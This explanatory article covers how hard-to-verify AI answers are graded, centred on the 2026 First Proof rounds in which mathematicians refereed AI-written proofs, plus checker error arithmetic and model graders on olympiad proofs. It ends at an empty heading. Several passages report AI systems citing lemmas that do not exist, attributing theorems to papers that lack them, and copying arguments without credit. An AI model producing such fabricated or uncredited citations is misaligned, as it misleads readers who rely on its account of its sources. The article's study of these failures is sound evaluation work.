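# Benchmarking AI answers that are hard to verify

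## Two kinds of questions whose answers are hard to judge

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same tasks to several language models (AI systems that read and write text) and use the scores to compare the models or track progress over time.

Most benchmarks score only the final answer. The model may write pages of reasoning, but it ends with a number, a formula or a letter, which a program compares with an answer key. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions across dozens of subjects, works this way. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, the paper that introduced it, describes multiple-choice and short-answer questions, each with a known solution that is easy to verify. FrontierMath has several hundred unpublished problems that take specialists hours or days, but as Abouzaid,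 Blumberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *First Proof*, every answer is still an integer or a symbolic expression. Nearly all the human work goes into writing the problems and the key. After that, a program can mark thousands of answers at almost no cost, and it gives the same marks every time.

Benchmark designers deliberately choose tasks that are easy to grade. *Good Benchmarks* (2026) requires that a program be able to check every task, almost certainly catching errors and accepting correct solutions, and advises rejecting any task with subjective grading, such as making a game more fun. That is sensible advice for a single benchmark, but if everybody follows it, the field mostly measures what is easy to grade. *benchmarking real work*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that benchmarks rarely include hard-to-grade tasks and that models tend to be better at the tasks they do include,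 so the scores probably overstate how well models would manage long stretches of real work. The research group Epoch AI now considers it obsolete to build benchmarks from text-only, easily graded tasks that take an expert a few hours, because models have largely mastered such tasks. Its *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) suggests, as one remedy, accepting outputs that are hard to grade.

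### What a final answer leaves out

*Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (Sheng, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) turned proofs into questions with short answers. One example asks for the largest constant C such that a + b ≥ C√(ab) for all positive numbers a and b. Suppose a model tries a = b = 1, sees that C can be at most 2, and answers 2. This matches the answer key, so the model gets full marks.

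But checking one case shows only that C cannot be larger than 2, not that a + b ≥ 2√(ab) for every other pair of numbers. To prove that, the model needed to add that (√a − √b)² is never negative, because it is a square, and that multiplying it out gives a + b − 2√(ab) ≥ 0. The shortcut also fails on a slightly different problem. With a + 4b on the left, a = b = 1 suggests that C = 5, but a = 4 and b = 1 shows that C cannot be larger than 4.

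Sheng and colleagues call this reliance on a toy case. The other common flaws on their list are logical gaps, unjustified numerical approximations and calculation errors. *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) documents similar flaws in answers to olympiad problems, including solutions that the model simply guessed. *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) examines how much this matters for scores, using hand checks of the proofs that came with correct final answers. Models with similar final-answer scores differed a good deal in how often their proofs were valid. However, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning shrinks for the best and largest models. The final-answer score is therefore probably a better guide to a strong model than it used to be, though nobody can tell how much better without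 reading the proofs.

An answer key can also be unfair to the model. Strict pass-or-fail marking rejects some valid claims that the benchmark's designers did not think of, a limitation that *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) acknowledges in its own tasks. Sometimes the problem or its key is wrong. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) cites an AI-assisted review, which Epoch AI announced in May 2026, that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the FrontierMath problems. Most benchmarks also give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* criticizes this practice because a model can then only gain by guessing.

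Better answer keys would fix some of this, but they would not help with a question that has no short answer to compare. When the task is to prove a given statement, the question already contains the conclusion, so only the steps are worth marking.

### Slow-to-verify questions and open-ended questions

A slow-to-verify question has an objectively correct answer, but an expert needs hours, days or longer to confirm it. For example, a model might offer a ten-page proof of a lemma, an intermediate result that a mathematician needs to prove a larger theorem. The proof is either valid or not, but to find out, a specialist has to read all ten pages and perhaps look up the papers it relies on. An answer key is little help, because the same lemma can have several correct proofs with hardly anything in common.

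Ten pages is a realistic length. First Proof tests AI systems on results that mathematicians have proved but not yet published. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the human solutions to some of its problems run to as many as twelve pages. *What the Machine Invented* (2026) describes some AI-written manuscripts of 170 to 200 pages, in which a reader may have to trace one idea across many sections.

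An open-ended question has many acceptable answers, and their quality is judged by experts or by later results. Suppose a patient writes that their back has hurt for three weeks and asks whether they need a scan. One doctor might explain why a scan often adds little and list the warning signs that would change that. Another might first ask about numbness, fever and past illness. Both replies could be good. A third reply could be entirely accurate and still be poor advice, because it frightens the patient or makes it easy to miss the one symptom that should send them to a hospital.

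The two kinds of questions differ in what it means when experts disagree. If two specialists apply the same standard to the lemma and reach opposite verdicts, at least one of them has made a mistake, and more work should reveal which. That question has a ground truth, a verdict that researchers take as correct and use to score an answer or a checking method. Two doctors may prefer different replies to the patient without either being mistaken. Researchers can then report an agreement rate, which is how often two graders give the same verdict on the same answer, or wait to see what happens to the patient.

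People often group these problems together under terms like "fuzzy" or "hard to verify", but *benchmarking real work* separates tasks whose goal is unclear from tasks whose goal is clear but hard to check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* goes further and compares the usual division of tasks into easy and hard to verify to "splitting birds into ravens and non-ravens". One commenter on that post expects AI to take over tasks that are hard to verify only because checking takes a lot of resources much sooner than the others, which is a good reason not to average the two kinds into one score.

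Many answers raise both problems. A proof can be correct but badly explained, or correct but missing credit for the ideas it uses. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a correct AI proof that closely followed a published argument by the mathematician Richard Schwartz, down to the letters it used as labels, without citing his paper. The organizers had told graders to give any correct and comprehensible proof at least "minor revisions", however bad its exposition or citations. A stricter rule would also have been reasonable.

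Even judging whether an answer is correct requires a standard. *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) uses two grading policies for mathematics. The first requires a rigorous olympiad solution, so a missing argument counts as a substantial error if it is necessary and nontrivial. The second accepts an expert's sketch, so the same gap can count as minor if the proof's author states the needed claim and gives a coherent route to it, and if nobody has found a reason why the route fails. A proof could therefore pass under one policy and fail under the other even if every grader read it correctly.

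Mathematics does have a stricter definition of proof. About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom of logic or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule. But in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, Nesterov (2026) reports knowing of no mathematician who has tried to submit an article in that form. Mathematicians write ordinary proofs for people, who fill in the routine steps as they read.

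### When checking is easier than solving

Checking an answer is often much less work than finding it. A sudoku can take half an hour to solve and a minute to check. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives this example and others in which checking takes as long as finding the answer, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a few seconds, but learning whether it does people any good would take years. Wei also observes that work done beforehand can make checking easier, such as preparing an answer key for a contest problem or a thorough set of tests for a computer program.

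*Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that the intuition from sudoku, that checking an answer is easier than finding one, comes from a biased sample, since people think of problems they picked because the answers are easy to check. In computer science, problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly form a class called NP.

A long proof in ordinary prose falls somewhere in between. Reading a correct and well-written proof usually takes far less effort than discovering it, but a fluent wrong proof is harder to check. For example, a 200-line calculation might turn a plus sign into a minus at line 140. Every later line follows from the one before it, the wording stays just as confident, and the result looks plausible. To be sure of catching the error, the reader has to check every line.

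The false step can also be a misused theorem. Abouzaid and colleagues describe an AI proof from the second batch, on an equation with random noise, that cited a known theorem as if it held at every point. The theorem holds only "almost everywhere", which allows exceptions on a set of points that has probability zero, and those exceptions were the whole difficulty of the problem. The specialists rejected the proof, and the organizers remarked that a non-expert would have had trouble pinpointing the error.

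One participant in the discussion of *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* offers a hopeful reply to this, using software as the example. Finding a security hole in a program is very hard, but confirming a correct report of one is quite easy. The same is true of the calculation above. Once someone points to the sign in line 140, anybody who can follow the algebra can settle the matter in a minute. This makes it easier to reject a wrong proof if somebody has found the flaw. It helps less with accepting a correct proof, because a lack of complaints may only mean that nobody looked hard enough.

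### How often an accepted answer is right

Every practical checking method makes some mistakes. Its false accept rate is the share of wrong answers that it passes, and its false reject rate is the share of right answers that it fails. Readers most want to know how likely an accepted answer is to be right, which depends on both rates and on the share of all the checked answers that are right.

Suppose a model answers 1,000 hard questions and gets 100 of them right. The checker rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. It therefore accepts 90 of the 100 right answers and 180 of the 900 wrong ones, so only one third of the 270 answers it accepts are right.

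In general, let p be the share of answers that are right, r the false reject rate and a the false accept rate. Then

share of accepted answers that are right = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a]

With the same checker and a model that is right half the time, the share rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 82%. So a checker that works well enough on easy questions can be close to useless on hard ones, even if its error rates are the same on both.

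For hard questions, the false accept rate matters most. If the checker in the example never rejected a right answer, the share of accepted answers that are right would barely rise, from 33% to 36%. Cutting false accepts from 20% to 2% instead would raise it to 83%. To reach 90%, the checker could accept only about one in 90 wrong answers.

A single figure for the checker's accuracy doesn't show all this. The checker in the example gives the correct verdict on 810 of the 1,000 answers, but a checker that rejected every answer would be correct on 900. The checker's errors also inflate the model's score. Counting accepted answers as right would give the model 27% when its true score is 10%, and correcting the figure would require knowing both of the checker's error rates.

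Repeated attempts make false accepts more dangerous. Many teams now wrap their models in a harness, which is software that calls one or more models many times to draft, check and revise an answer. Suppose the model cannot solve a question, and the harness keeps drafting answers until this checker accepts one. If the checker's mistakes on different drafts are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of ten wrong drafts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. The mistakes may not be independent, since a checker that misses an error once may well miss it every time.

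### Ways of judging

The most direct method is to hire a referee, a human expert who checks an answer in full, as a journal reviewer does. A model grader, which is a language model that scores another model's answer, is much cheaper, and researchers can compare its marks with those of human experts. In mathematics, an author can also write a formal proof in a language such as Lean, so that a program can check every step. Some benchmark designers pose problems that nobody has solved, so a model can't look up the answer. In debate, two models argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less about the question than they do. Researchers can test any of these methods on a proxy task, which has a known answer and stands in for the tasks without one.

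Answers to open-ended questions are usually graded with a rubric, a written list of criteria, each worth points. For *CL-bench* (2026), experts wrote the criteria as yes-or-no questions, about 17 per task, such as whether the response gives a film's production budget as the source states it. A language model marks the responses. Another method is blind comparison, in which experts see two answers side by side, without knowing who or what wrote them, and choose the better one. For a research idea, experts can rate the proposal, and then someone can carry out the project to check the ratings.

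## First Proof: mathematicians referee AI proofs of unpublished results

First Proof is a project in which mathematicians read AI-written proofs in full and decide whether they are correct. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford University conceived it with Rachel Ward of the University of Texas at Austin, and they run it with Nikhil Srivastava and Lauren Williams. The organizers know that each problem has a solution, but the solutions are unpublished, so a model can't have read them in training or find them on the web. The organizers held rounds in February, June and October 2026.

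### February: open entry and no formal grading

In the first round, Abouzaid and colleagues posted ten questions from their own work and released the solutions about a week later. Each solution was a proof of roughly five pages or less. Anybody could try the questions with any AI system. The organizers didn't call this a benchmark. They wrote that ten questions were too few, that they had no formal grading scheme, and that only a human expert could assess an answer.

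Mathematicians discussed the answers on a public message board. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof’s second batch of math problems test AI* that AI systems together solved at least six of the ten problems, but that the organizers found some answers nearly impossible to vet.

The mathematicians who wrote the questions also commented on the failed answers, and their comments help explain the difficulty. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts these comments by type of error. One question, from the mathematician Martin Hairer, was whether a probability measure from quantum field theory keeps the same events of probability zero when a fixed smooth function is added to every random field. It does not. A model answered that it does, and most of its reasoning was valid. But it started from the premise that Hairer's measure has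 the same events of probability zero as a simpler measure, and called this "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". The premise is false in three dimensions, which was the point of the question. A reader from another field would see a standard-sounding fact followed by correct steps.

Other failures took work to find for different reasons. On a topology question, several runs cited lemmas that do not exist, and a checker would have to search for the source to discover this. On a question about smoothing a surface with flat faces, a model handled each small region correctly but never showed that the regions fit together. Abouzaid, who had posed that question, remarked that such a proof looks complete.

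The organizers also couldn't confirm how much of the work the AI systems had done alone. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how one entry was produced. The company's researchers ran an internal model still in training. They sometimes suggested that it retry a promising strategy, asked it to expand parts of a proof after experts had commented, and passed drafts between it and ChatGPT for checking. For some problems, they picked the best of several attempts. People therefore did some of the checking before anyone outside the company saw an answer, and outsiders can't tell how many wrong drafts were thrown away. OpenAI acknowledged that the process was less clean than a controlled evaluation.

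Even with this help, the researchers first thought their proof for Problem 2 was likely correct, then concluded from the organizers' commentary and further discussion that it was wrong. They still rated at least five other proofs as very likely correct.

### June: the organizers run the systems and recruit referees

For the second round, the organizers founded a nonprofit and redesigned the procedure. In March, Abouzaid and colleagues began asking mathematicians in many fields for problems that needed an unusual idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor wrote out the proof with references and recorded in advance how new the argument was, how it worked and how hard the problem had been. Contributors also promised not to discuss the problem with an AI system outside controlled tests, and not to work for AI companies from March through September. An expert then refereed each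 human proof, since a mistake in it could mislead the people who later graded the AI answers.

In late April the contributors tried their problems on public models, including versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, with a 30-minute limit and no data retention by the companies. The organizers wanted problems that a model could understand but could not solve by a standard method or by copying a closely related published proof. They dropped two problems at this stage. A model immediately reduced one to a known result, and a model's search on the other found a paper from which the answer quickly followed. The models solved none of the remaining ten.

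The organizers ran the entrants themselves, on fresh rented servers. Each entrant had to supply code that called publicly available models and that the organizers were free to publish. The code received all ten problems at once and had 24 hours to return answers of up to 12 pages each, with no human help. One entrant was ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, working from a single prompt. The others were academic harnesses: ProofCouncil from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, the UCLA Moonshot Harness, and Momus from Princeton. According to Moskowitz, the organizers turned down offers to test companies' unreleased models because they wanted results about systems that other mathematicians could use.

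Before grading, the editors replaced the systems' names with those of random animals, such as Ocelot and Badger. Helped by suggestions from the problem authors, they recruited three referees for each problem, 30 in all. Each answer went to two or three of them, depending on how intricate it looked. The referees met at Harvard for two days in early June. They could ask one another to clarify mathematical points but had to make their own judgments.

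Each referee chose one of four verdicts: essentially flawless, minor revisions, major revisions, or reject. The first two counted as a pass. Mathematics journals apply a similar standard, which Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* describes as somewhat murky. To make the standard clearer, the organizers told unsure referees to call a revision minor if they would trust a mathematician who knows the field to repair the error without anyone reviewing the repair, and major otherwise.

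This test suits slow-to-verify questions because its verdict depends on how much checking is left. A wrong sign and a missing lemma both leave a proof incomplete, but an expert has to read the lemma once someone supplies it. The test still relies on a guess about a repair that nobody has made.

Finally, the editors read the reports and settled on one verdict for each answer. They passed 17 of the 39 answers, five of them as essentially flawless. They asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19. Seven of the ten problems had at least one passing answer.

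| System | Main base model | Answers that passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | (used directly) | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 |

ProofCouncil solved six problems in June by the editors' decisions: Problems 1, 2, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Repeated errors from OpenAI's servers stopped it from answering Problem 6, so there was no proof to referee. The editors thought it would plausibly have passed, because its base model did and ProofCouncil had done at least as well as that model on every other problem. Scientific American gave ProofCouncil's score as "six or seven" and attributed the uncertainty to borderline answers. In October, First Proof (2026) wrote that ProofCouncil's new score of nine was two more than before, which implies seven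 in June.

Spending more on computing did not reliably help. The UCLA harness cost about 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, its base model, and passed the same five problems. ProofCouncil passed two problems that ChatGPT failed, including one on an equation with random noise, where its new approach impressed the referees. Its answer to Problem 4 cost $951, but the referees rejected it.

These figures leave out the work of grading. Thirty referees working for two days make 60 working days, or about a day and a half per answer. Each answer had two or three referees, so each report took between half and three quarters of a day on average. The organizers gave each referee modest research funding. Moskowitz reports that Williams told Scientific American that grading an AI-generated solution is "kind of a painful, thankless task", and that Abouzaid named the difficulty of checking as a main finding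 of the round.

### Problem 3 and its referee reports

Problem 3, from Aleksa Milojević and Benny Sudakov of ETH Zurich, illustrates the referees' task. It starts with a set of nonnegative weights that add up to 1. Each weight gets its own coin toss, which comes up heads with probability p, and the weights whose coins come up heads are added together. This total is p on average. The problem is to find the values of p for which the total is at least p with probability at least p, whatever the weights.

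Some values of p are easy to rule out. With p = 0.4 and three equal weights, one head gives a total of only 1/3, so at least two coins must come up heads. This has probability 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352, which is less than 0.4. The same three weights rule out every p between 1/3 and 1/2. Two equal weights rule out every p between 1/2 and 1, because both coins must then come up heads and p² is less than p.

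The inequality always holds when p = 1/k for a whole number k, and the proof is short. If each weight gets one of k colors at random, the total weight of any one color has the same distribution as the total for the coins that came up heads. The weights of all the colors add up to 1, so at least one color always has weight 1/k or more. Every color has the same chance of reaching 1/k, so that chance must be at least 1/k.

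The other values of p between 0 and 1/3 are harder, and the human solution does not settle all of them. Milojević and Sudakov linked the problem to the Manickam–Miklós–Singhi conjecture. The conjecture is that if n numbers have a sum of at least zero, and n is at least 4k, then at least a fraction k/n of all groups of k of those numbers also have a sum of at least zero. After almost 40 years, mathematicians have proved only part of it. Milojević and Sudakov used that part to prove the inequality for all p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. They suspect that proving it for all p up to 1/3 may be about as hard as proving the conjecture.

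ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and the UCLA harness both tried to prove it up to 1/3. Both proofs depended on two lemmas, which they cited from the literature. The first compares a weighted total with a plain count of heads, and the second concerns how often such a count reaches its average. The referees found neither lemma in the sources that ChatGPT cited, and the UCLA harness's sources didn't seem to contain them either. The referees constructed an explicit counterexample to the UCLA version of the first lemma. For ChatGPT's version, they noted that even a slightly weaker statement would imply a form of another open conjecture, probably at least as hard as the first. The rest of ChatGPT's argument was straightforward and appeared correct, so a reader who trusted the citations could easily have accepted it. All five reports on these two answers recommended rejection.

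Momus's proof of the inequality for p = 1/k used a published argument without citing it, and its claim that no other positive value of p works was wrong. The referees rejected that answer too.

ProofCouncil attempted a less complete answer than ChatGPT and UCLA did. It found counterexamples for p above 1/3, proved the case p = 1/k, and added a family of cases that appears to be new, p = 2/k for k ≥ 6. It missed the link to the conjecture, so it did not get the result for very small p. All three referees recommended minor revisions.

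ProofCouncil therefore passed with an answer that leaves most values below 1/3 open. The verdict is defensible, since the human solution also leaves values open and the referees judged ProofCouncil's mathematics correct and new. But a pass here shows less than a pass on Problem 7, where one counterexample settled the question. If the editors had required everything in the human solution, ProofCouncil would have scored five, and the number of problems solved by at least one system would have dropped to six, since no other system passed Problem 3.

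### Missing and invented citations

Some of the June answers that passed did not properly credit the proof they followed, which would have been a problem at a journal. The argument by Schwartz mentioned earlier was a proof about paper Möbius bands. His Problem 2 asked for a similar result in a different setting, and three systems passed by translating that proof. ProofCouncil never cited Schwartz's paper. The UCLA harness cited older papers on the subject but not his. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited it only as background for the second half of its argument, though the first half followed it closely. One referee, evidently Schwartz himself, wrote that "it is pretty shocking that mine is not" among the UCLA harness's citations.

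On Problem 4, ChatGPT attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by the problem's author, Larry Guth. The theorem was essentially the result ChatGPT had to prove, and the paper contains nothing like it, so the proof was worthless. The translations of Schwartz's proof were also poorly attributed, but their mathematics was sound. Abouzaid and colleagues list citation faults in at least eight of ChatGPT's ten answers.

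The referees also noticed that the systems tended to explain easy steps at length and hard ones briefly. In Problem 9, for instance, the UCLA harness justified a step with "because (d-1)-b=d-b-1". An answer to Problem 8 spent pages on easy material but covered the crucial step in one vague paragraph, citing important works that had nothing to do with the claim. The length and number of citations in such a proof don't help much in finding where an error might be.

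### October: three scores and negative marks

The June verdict "minor revisions" could mean a small mathematical error or a correct proof with uncredited sources, and only the referees' notes showed which. In October, referees scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately, under the rules in First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026). The organizers also raised the limit on human proofs to 12 pages. Thirty reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymous answers.

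Five systems took part. OpenAI entered GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic supplied Siege, a harness for its Claude Opus 5.5 model. ProofCouncil returned with newer models, and a second academic team entered a harness called MerLean. The fifth system, Humanize, ran on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download and run it.

The organizers introduced negative marks so that a system would score better by leaving a problem blank than by submitting a wrong proof. According to Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, correctness scores run from −1 to 1, and a declined problem gets 0. The organizers average the referees' scores and count an answer as correct if the average is at least 0.5.

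Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1, and declining to answer 0. A system with probability q of being right can expect q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 points from answering, so it should decline whenever q is below one half. This requires a good estimate of q, so negative marking also tests whether a system can recognize its own bad proofs.

Siege declined five problems and got three of the other five right. If it had submitted wrong proofs for the five it declined, its total score would have fallen, but the headline count would still be three correct out of ten. The share of submitted proofs that were right is more useful to someone deciding whether to trust a proof. Siege's share was 60%, still below GPT-6 Astra's 70%, though five proofs are very few to judge by.

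First Proof reports that ProofCouncil got nine of the ten problems right at a cost of $1,888, GPT-6 Astra got seven for $36, and MerLean got four. GPT-6 Astra solved the one problem that ProofCouncil missed, which was on geodesic boundaries, so every problem had at least one correct answer.

The answers were weaker in citations and exposition than in correctness. The reviewers judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten answers and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's answers had a negative average score for exposition. A combined score would have made it hard to tell whether a system was bad at mathematics or at writing it up.

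Humanize got nothing right and cost about $2,000. Reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, the leading model of December 2025. The organizers concluded that open-weight systems lag further behind on research mathematics than on general benchmarks, where Epoch AI had measured a gap of about four months in May. But they tested only one open-weight model in one harness, so they can't separate the model's weaknesses from the harness's. In the next round, planned for January 2027, the organizers will test open-weight systems separately to learn how they fail.

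### How much ten problems can show

A 95% Wilson interval is a standard way to estimate which underlying success rates fit an observed score. If a system solves a share s of n problems, the interval runs between

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96.

The range is about 60% to 98% for ProofCouncil's nine out of ten, 40% to 89% for GPT-6 Astra's seven, and 0% to 28% for Humanize's zero. The first two ranges overlap a good deal.

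Since all the systems faced the same problems, it is better to compare them problem by problem. ProofCouncil solved three that GPT-6 Astra failed, and GPT-6 Astra solved one that ProofCouncil failed. If each of these four problems had been equally likely to favor either system, a split of three to one or wider would happen five times in eight. So the October results are weak evidence that ProofCouncil is better than the model it is built on, let alone that it is worth 52 times the price. There is much stronger evidence of a gap between ProofCouncil and Humanize, since a nine-to-zero split in either direction would happen by chance only once in 256 times.

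These calculations don't account for technical failures. Each system had only one run, and in June ProofCouncil lost an entire problem to server errors. The Momus team found signs that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its calls to the model.

Abouzaid and colleagues conceded in February that ten questions were too few for a benchmark. They explained that a typical mathematician might come up with and solve only a few suitable questions a year. In June they formalized the grading and began calling the test a benchmark, but they still used only ten questions.

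The choice of problems also affects the scores. Pre-testing on models removes problems that are easy for AI, so the systems would probably do better on a random sample of lemmas from working mathematicians. The organizers pre-tested the problems so that skill at searching the literature wouldn't be mistaken for skill at solving problems. This removed only two problems in June, but it may have affected the entrants unequally. Momus ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had already failed on all ten problems in pre-testing. The other three systems relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, which the organizers could not pre-test because it wasn't available without data retention. This difference may partly explain Momus's score of one out of ten.

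The page limit pushes scores the other way, because it excludes long proofs. Abouzaid and colleagues attributed the five-page limit to the technical limits of public AI systems, and admitted that many of the questions were too minor to publish on their own. They later raised the limit to eight pages and then to 12. A short proof can still take a long time to find. The mathematicians behind June's Problem 6 spent four to five months on it, and two of the three systems that answered it wrote essentially flawless proofs. Guth estimated that he spent a third of his working time for about two weeks on Problem 4, and no system made substantial progress on it.

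The tests also start after a mathematician has chosen the question and defined its terms. The organizers consider this earlier work at least as important as finding proofs, and said in June that they had no concrete proposal for measuring it. Even a score of nine out of ten therefore covers only part of a mathematician's research.

AI companies help pay for the project. It had no outside funding in February, but by June the organizers were seeking unrestricted donations from companies whose systems they might test, and had received money from Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had systems in the October round. The organizers say that the donations pay for work such as writing problems and grading answers, that none of the money goes to the editors or the foundation's directors, and that they publish their expenses.

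Hiding the systems' names from the referees gives further protection, but the editors knew which system had written each answer when they settled the verdicts in June. They published the proofs, the referee reports and their reasons, so outsiders can look for favoritism. The companies could still have some influence without changing any verdict, since the project needs money for every new round.

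### When referees disagree

The June referees usually agreed. The editors' summaries of the 39 answers describe no case in which one referee wanted to pass an answer and another wanted to fail it, though they do describe smaller disagreements. For the first system's answer to Problem 1, one referee asked for minor revisions and another found it essentially flawless. For ProofCouncil's answer to Problem 8, the referees debated whether to reject the proof or ask for major revisions. The proof relied on a supposedly known fact that is not in the literature. The referees thought the fact was probably true and spent a long time looking for a proof of it, but agreed that proving it would take substantial work. Neither disagreement affected whether the answer passed.

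That is encouraging, but the referees were in the same building and could talk to each other, so their verdicts were not fully independent. Two referees can also miss the same error. The procedure did not test the referees, for example by mixing in a few proofs with known mistakes, so their false accept rate is unknown.

Jiang and colleagues report that in October, four systems received full marks for correctness on each of two problems. The scores are averages, so every referee of those eight answers must have given the highest mark. GPT-6 Astra passed on the geodesic problem with 0.67, so at least one of its referees gave less than the highest mark. An answer can pass even if its referees are sharply divided, since a 1 and a 0 from two referees average exactly 0.5.

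Each round also uses up its problems. Once the organizers publish the solutions, later models may learn them in training, and any new system that tries the old problems needs new referees. Jiang and colleagues, who include members of the UCLA team, ran their own harness on the October problems without web access and recorded nine of the ten as solved. A language model inside the harness judged the proofs, and no expert has graded them. They warn against ranking this result alongside ProofCouncil's nine.

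## Model graders compared with human marks on written proofs

In June, First Proof needed 30 mathematicians for two days to judge 39 answers. Researchers who score a dozen models on hundreds of proofs can't get that much expert time, so they often use a model grader. The simplest grader is a model prompted to give a verdict on a proof, with only the problem and the proof to work from. Researchers can add a reference solution, a marking scheme that lists the marks for each part of a proof, and instructions on how strictly to apply the scheme. They can also run the grader several times and combine the results. To test the grader, they compare its marks with experts' marks on the same proofs.

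### Marks out of seven on olympiad proofs

*Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) reports such a test on its own dataset, ProofBench, which has 145 problems from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam. The models o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote a proof for every problem. Five people with olympiad or Putnam experience then marked the 435 proofs from 0 to 7.

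Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the marking schemes from reference solutions. In one problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), the task is to prove that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme awards one mark for reducing the problem to a simpler case and two marks for each of three later steps. The experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable. The experts used the schemes as guides, so a valid alternative method could still earn full marks. When two experts marked the same proof, their marks differed by at most one 87.5% of the time.

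Several metrics measure how far a grader's marks are from the experts'. Suppose the experts give three proofs 7, 2 and 0, and the grader gives them 6, 4 and 1. The grader is off by 1, 2 and 1, so its mean absolute error is 4/3, or about 1.3 marks. Its bias, which keeps the signs, is (−1 + 2 + 1)/3, or about +0.7, so its marks are too high on average. Its root mean square error, the square root of the average squared error, is √2, or about 1.4. This metric gives large errors more weight than the mean absolute error does.

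Ma and colleagues tried six models as graders. These are the results for o3, the most accurate of them:

| What o3 received besides the problem and proof | Mean absolute error | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.68 | +0.92 |
| Reference solution | 1.33 | +0.48 |
| Marking scheme | 1.07 | −0.38 |
| Both | 0.96 | −0.01 |

The marking scheme helped every model more than the reference solution did. The other five graders had smaller errors with the scheme alone than with both the scheme and the solution. The choice of model mattered most. GPT-4o, working from only the problem and proof, was off by 3.0 marks on average. Instructions had a smaller effect. o3 did better with flexible instructions, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini did better when told to follow the scheme literally. Asking a model to list errors before assigning a mark helped o4-mini but made o3 worse.

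The final design, ProofGrader, gives o3 both documents and takes the median of five runs. Taking the median reduced the mean absolute error to 0.93, from an average of 0.98 for single runs. ProofGrader came within one mark of the experts on 78% of proofs, about ten percentage points below the experts' agreement with each other. It had some advantage in this comparison because it used the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a newly generated scheme for each problem, its marks were further from the experts', even though the experts had not followed their schemes strictly.

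Ospanov, Feng and colleagues set a harder test in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (October 2026). They took correct solutions to the six problems of USAMO 2025 and inserted errors, such as a lemma applied without justification, each chosen to lose the solution particular marks. Two experts marked the resulting 48 solutions.

Their main metric is the quadratic weighted kappa. Let O(i, j) be the number of solutions that got mark i from the expert and j from the grader. Let E(i, j) be the number to expect if both handed out the same marks as before but in random order. Then

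kappa = 1 − Σ(i − j)² O(i, j) / Σ(i − j)² E(i, j)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The formula squares the differences, so a disagreement of two marks counts four times as much as a disagreement of one.

The two experts' agreement with each other was 0.76. No model reached 0.70 in the standard tests, even with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best score without them was 0.53. With ProofGrader's instructions, o3 had a root mean square error of about 1.2 marks on ProofBench, but four newer models had errors between 2.1 and 3.0 here. The planted mistakes are probably harder to spot than most natural ones, so the larger grading errors don't mean that graders got worse. With only 48 solutions to six problems, small differences between models mean little.

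Ospanov and colleagues also found a method that helped some models. The grader writes a defense of each mark from 0 to 7, then rates how fair each defense is, putting more effort into the marks that look most promising. Compared with a majority vote using ProofGrader's instructions, this raised the kappa of Gemini 3 Pro from 0.46 to 0.63 but left DeepSeek-V4-Flash at 0.66. The method needs a reference solution, so it can't grade a proof of a result that nobody has proved before.

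### Verdicts on every step

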